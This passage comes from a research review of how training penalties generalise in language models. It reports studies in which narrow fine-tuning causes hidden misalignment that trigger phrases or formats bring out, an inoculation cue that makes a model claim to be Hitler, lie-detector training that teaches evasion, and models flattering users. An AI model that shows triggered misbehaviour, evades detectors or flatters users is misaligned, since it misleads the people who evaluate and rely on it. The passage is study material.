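The customers were equally happy at first, so their immediate ratings did not distinguish the two models. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, but it shows that the problem affects real people and that changing the information the scorer has can largely fix it. In the formula, this change removes the extra reward for the harmful form.

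### Contexts that the training doesn't reach

Harmful behaviour can also persist in some contexts but not others. A developer may see a model behave well in ordinary conversation and miss that it behaves badly when asked to write code.

When penalising insults on one prompt changes the model's output on another, the change depends on how the training generalises through the model's shared parameters. Rescaling can't explain it, because the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1 separately, so making insults rarer on one prompt doesn't free any probability for another.

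*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested common ways to prevent a known effect called emergent misalignment. In this effect, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, may start giving harmful advice or praising Nazis in unrelated conversations. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the results concern imitation, not penalties.

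Mixing bad training examples with good ones can produce misalignment that standard questions miss. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when "I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

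The effect was stronger with insecure code. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code and 10% were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when instructed to format the answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the rate with that instruction was still 22.3%.

Another way is to train on good examples afterwards, which is closer to what developers do when they find a problem. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a model previously trained on insecure code seemed well behaved. The Python instruction raised its rate of misaligned answers about tenfold, but only to 0.41%, so the further training had removed nearly all of the bad behaviour with or without the instruction. This is a much weaker result than with mixed data, though even 0.41% could matter in a widely used product.

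A third way, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, in the hope that the model won't show it without the instruction. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that fitted Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this instruction, most of the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the instruction was present, the inoculated models nearly always claimed to be Hitler. Some also did so after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

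Here the bad behaviour became more common in one context than it was without the intervention. In the other experiments, it mostly persisted in contexts that the good examples didn't cover. The inoculation result doesn't always hold, because when training used a different instruction, only very similar instructions brought the behaviour back.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written itself, that prompt led to misaligned answers on unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Prompts that were similar to the inoculation prompt, or that had the opposite meaning, no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

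The other change, including written reasoning in the training examples, lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. When the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the answers that had followed it, the rate still fell to 6.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the text of the reasoning, perhaps the format of the examples.

Both changes make the training more like modern reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own output and often reason first. That is mildly reassuring, but the team didn't test reinforcement learning itself. Their results show that a model can get a clean score on standard questions and still have problems. Finding those problems requires test prompts that resemble the bad training data, and developers often don't know which of their data is bad.

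### Penalties that reach further

Harmful content can take many forms that scorers miss. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) found in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* that toxicity classifiers miss much of the implicit toxicity that language models can produce. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with lie detectors can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. According to their summary of work by Baker and colleagues, penalising a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

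But harmful content doesn't always move into a gap in the scorer. In the same study of implicit toxicity, when a toxicity classifier supplied the penalty, the model moved mainly towards non-toxic replies, even though the classifier was bad at recognising implicit toxicity. This would fit the ratio test if the classifier still gave veiled insults slightly worse scores than harmless replies. When β is low, even a small difference in scores can discourage veiled insults, whether or not the classifier labels them as toxic.

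Some experiments described earlier suggest the same thing. When Coalson and colleagues used DPO against toxic text, implicit toxicity fell by a little over a quarter, about as much as explicit toxicity. If the penalty had acted only on explicit toxicity, rescaling would have made implicit toxicity slightly more common. Part of the fall may come from explicit toxicity that the second classifier also flagged. Ren and Sutherland also found that penalising one response lowered the probability of its paraphrases. In the experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, explicit bias nearly disappeared, while implicit bias persisted but didn't grow.

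Better rewards for honesty can also improve a model's behaviour on other tasks. *RLHS* trained one model only on shopping conversations, using ratings from simulated customers who had learned the outcome. Its average score on four hallucination tests improved from 0.44 to 0.50, while the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43. The first model also became slightly less inclined to agree with users just to please them, and better at protecting private information.

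Penalties can reduce harmful content in forms they weren't applied to, most clearly in other languages. According to *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), training several multilingual models with DPO against toxic English text also made them less toxic in other languages. This happens because the same neurons promote toxic text across languages, so training that makes them less active in English makes them less active in other languages too. The effect was larger in languages whose sentences the model represents similarly to their English translations. The tests covered only languages that the Perspective classifier can score, which leaves out those with little digital text, and they didn't examine insults specific to a culture.

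If this explanation is right, a penalty should also reduce harmful forms that the model represents much like the penalised ones, but not those it represents differently. That would also fit Sun and colleagues' finding that Llama 3's safety training had little effect on the words "black" and "white" when the model treated them as colours.
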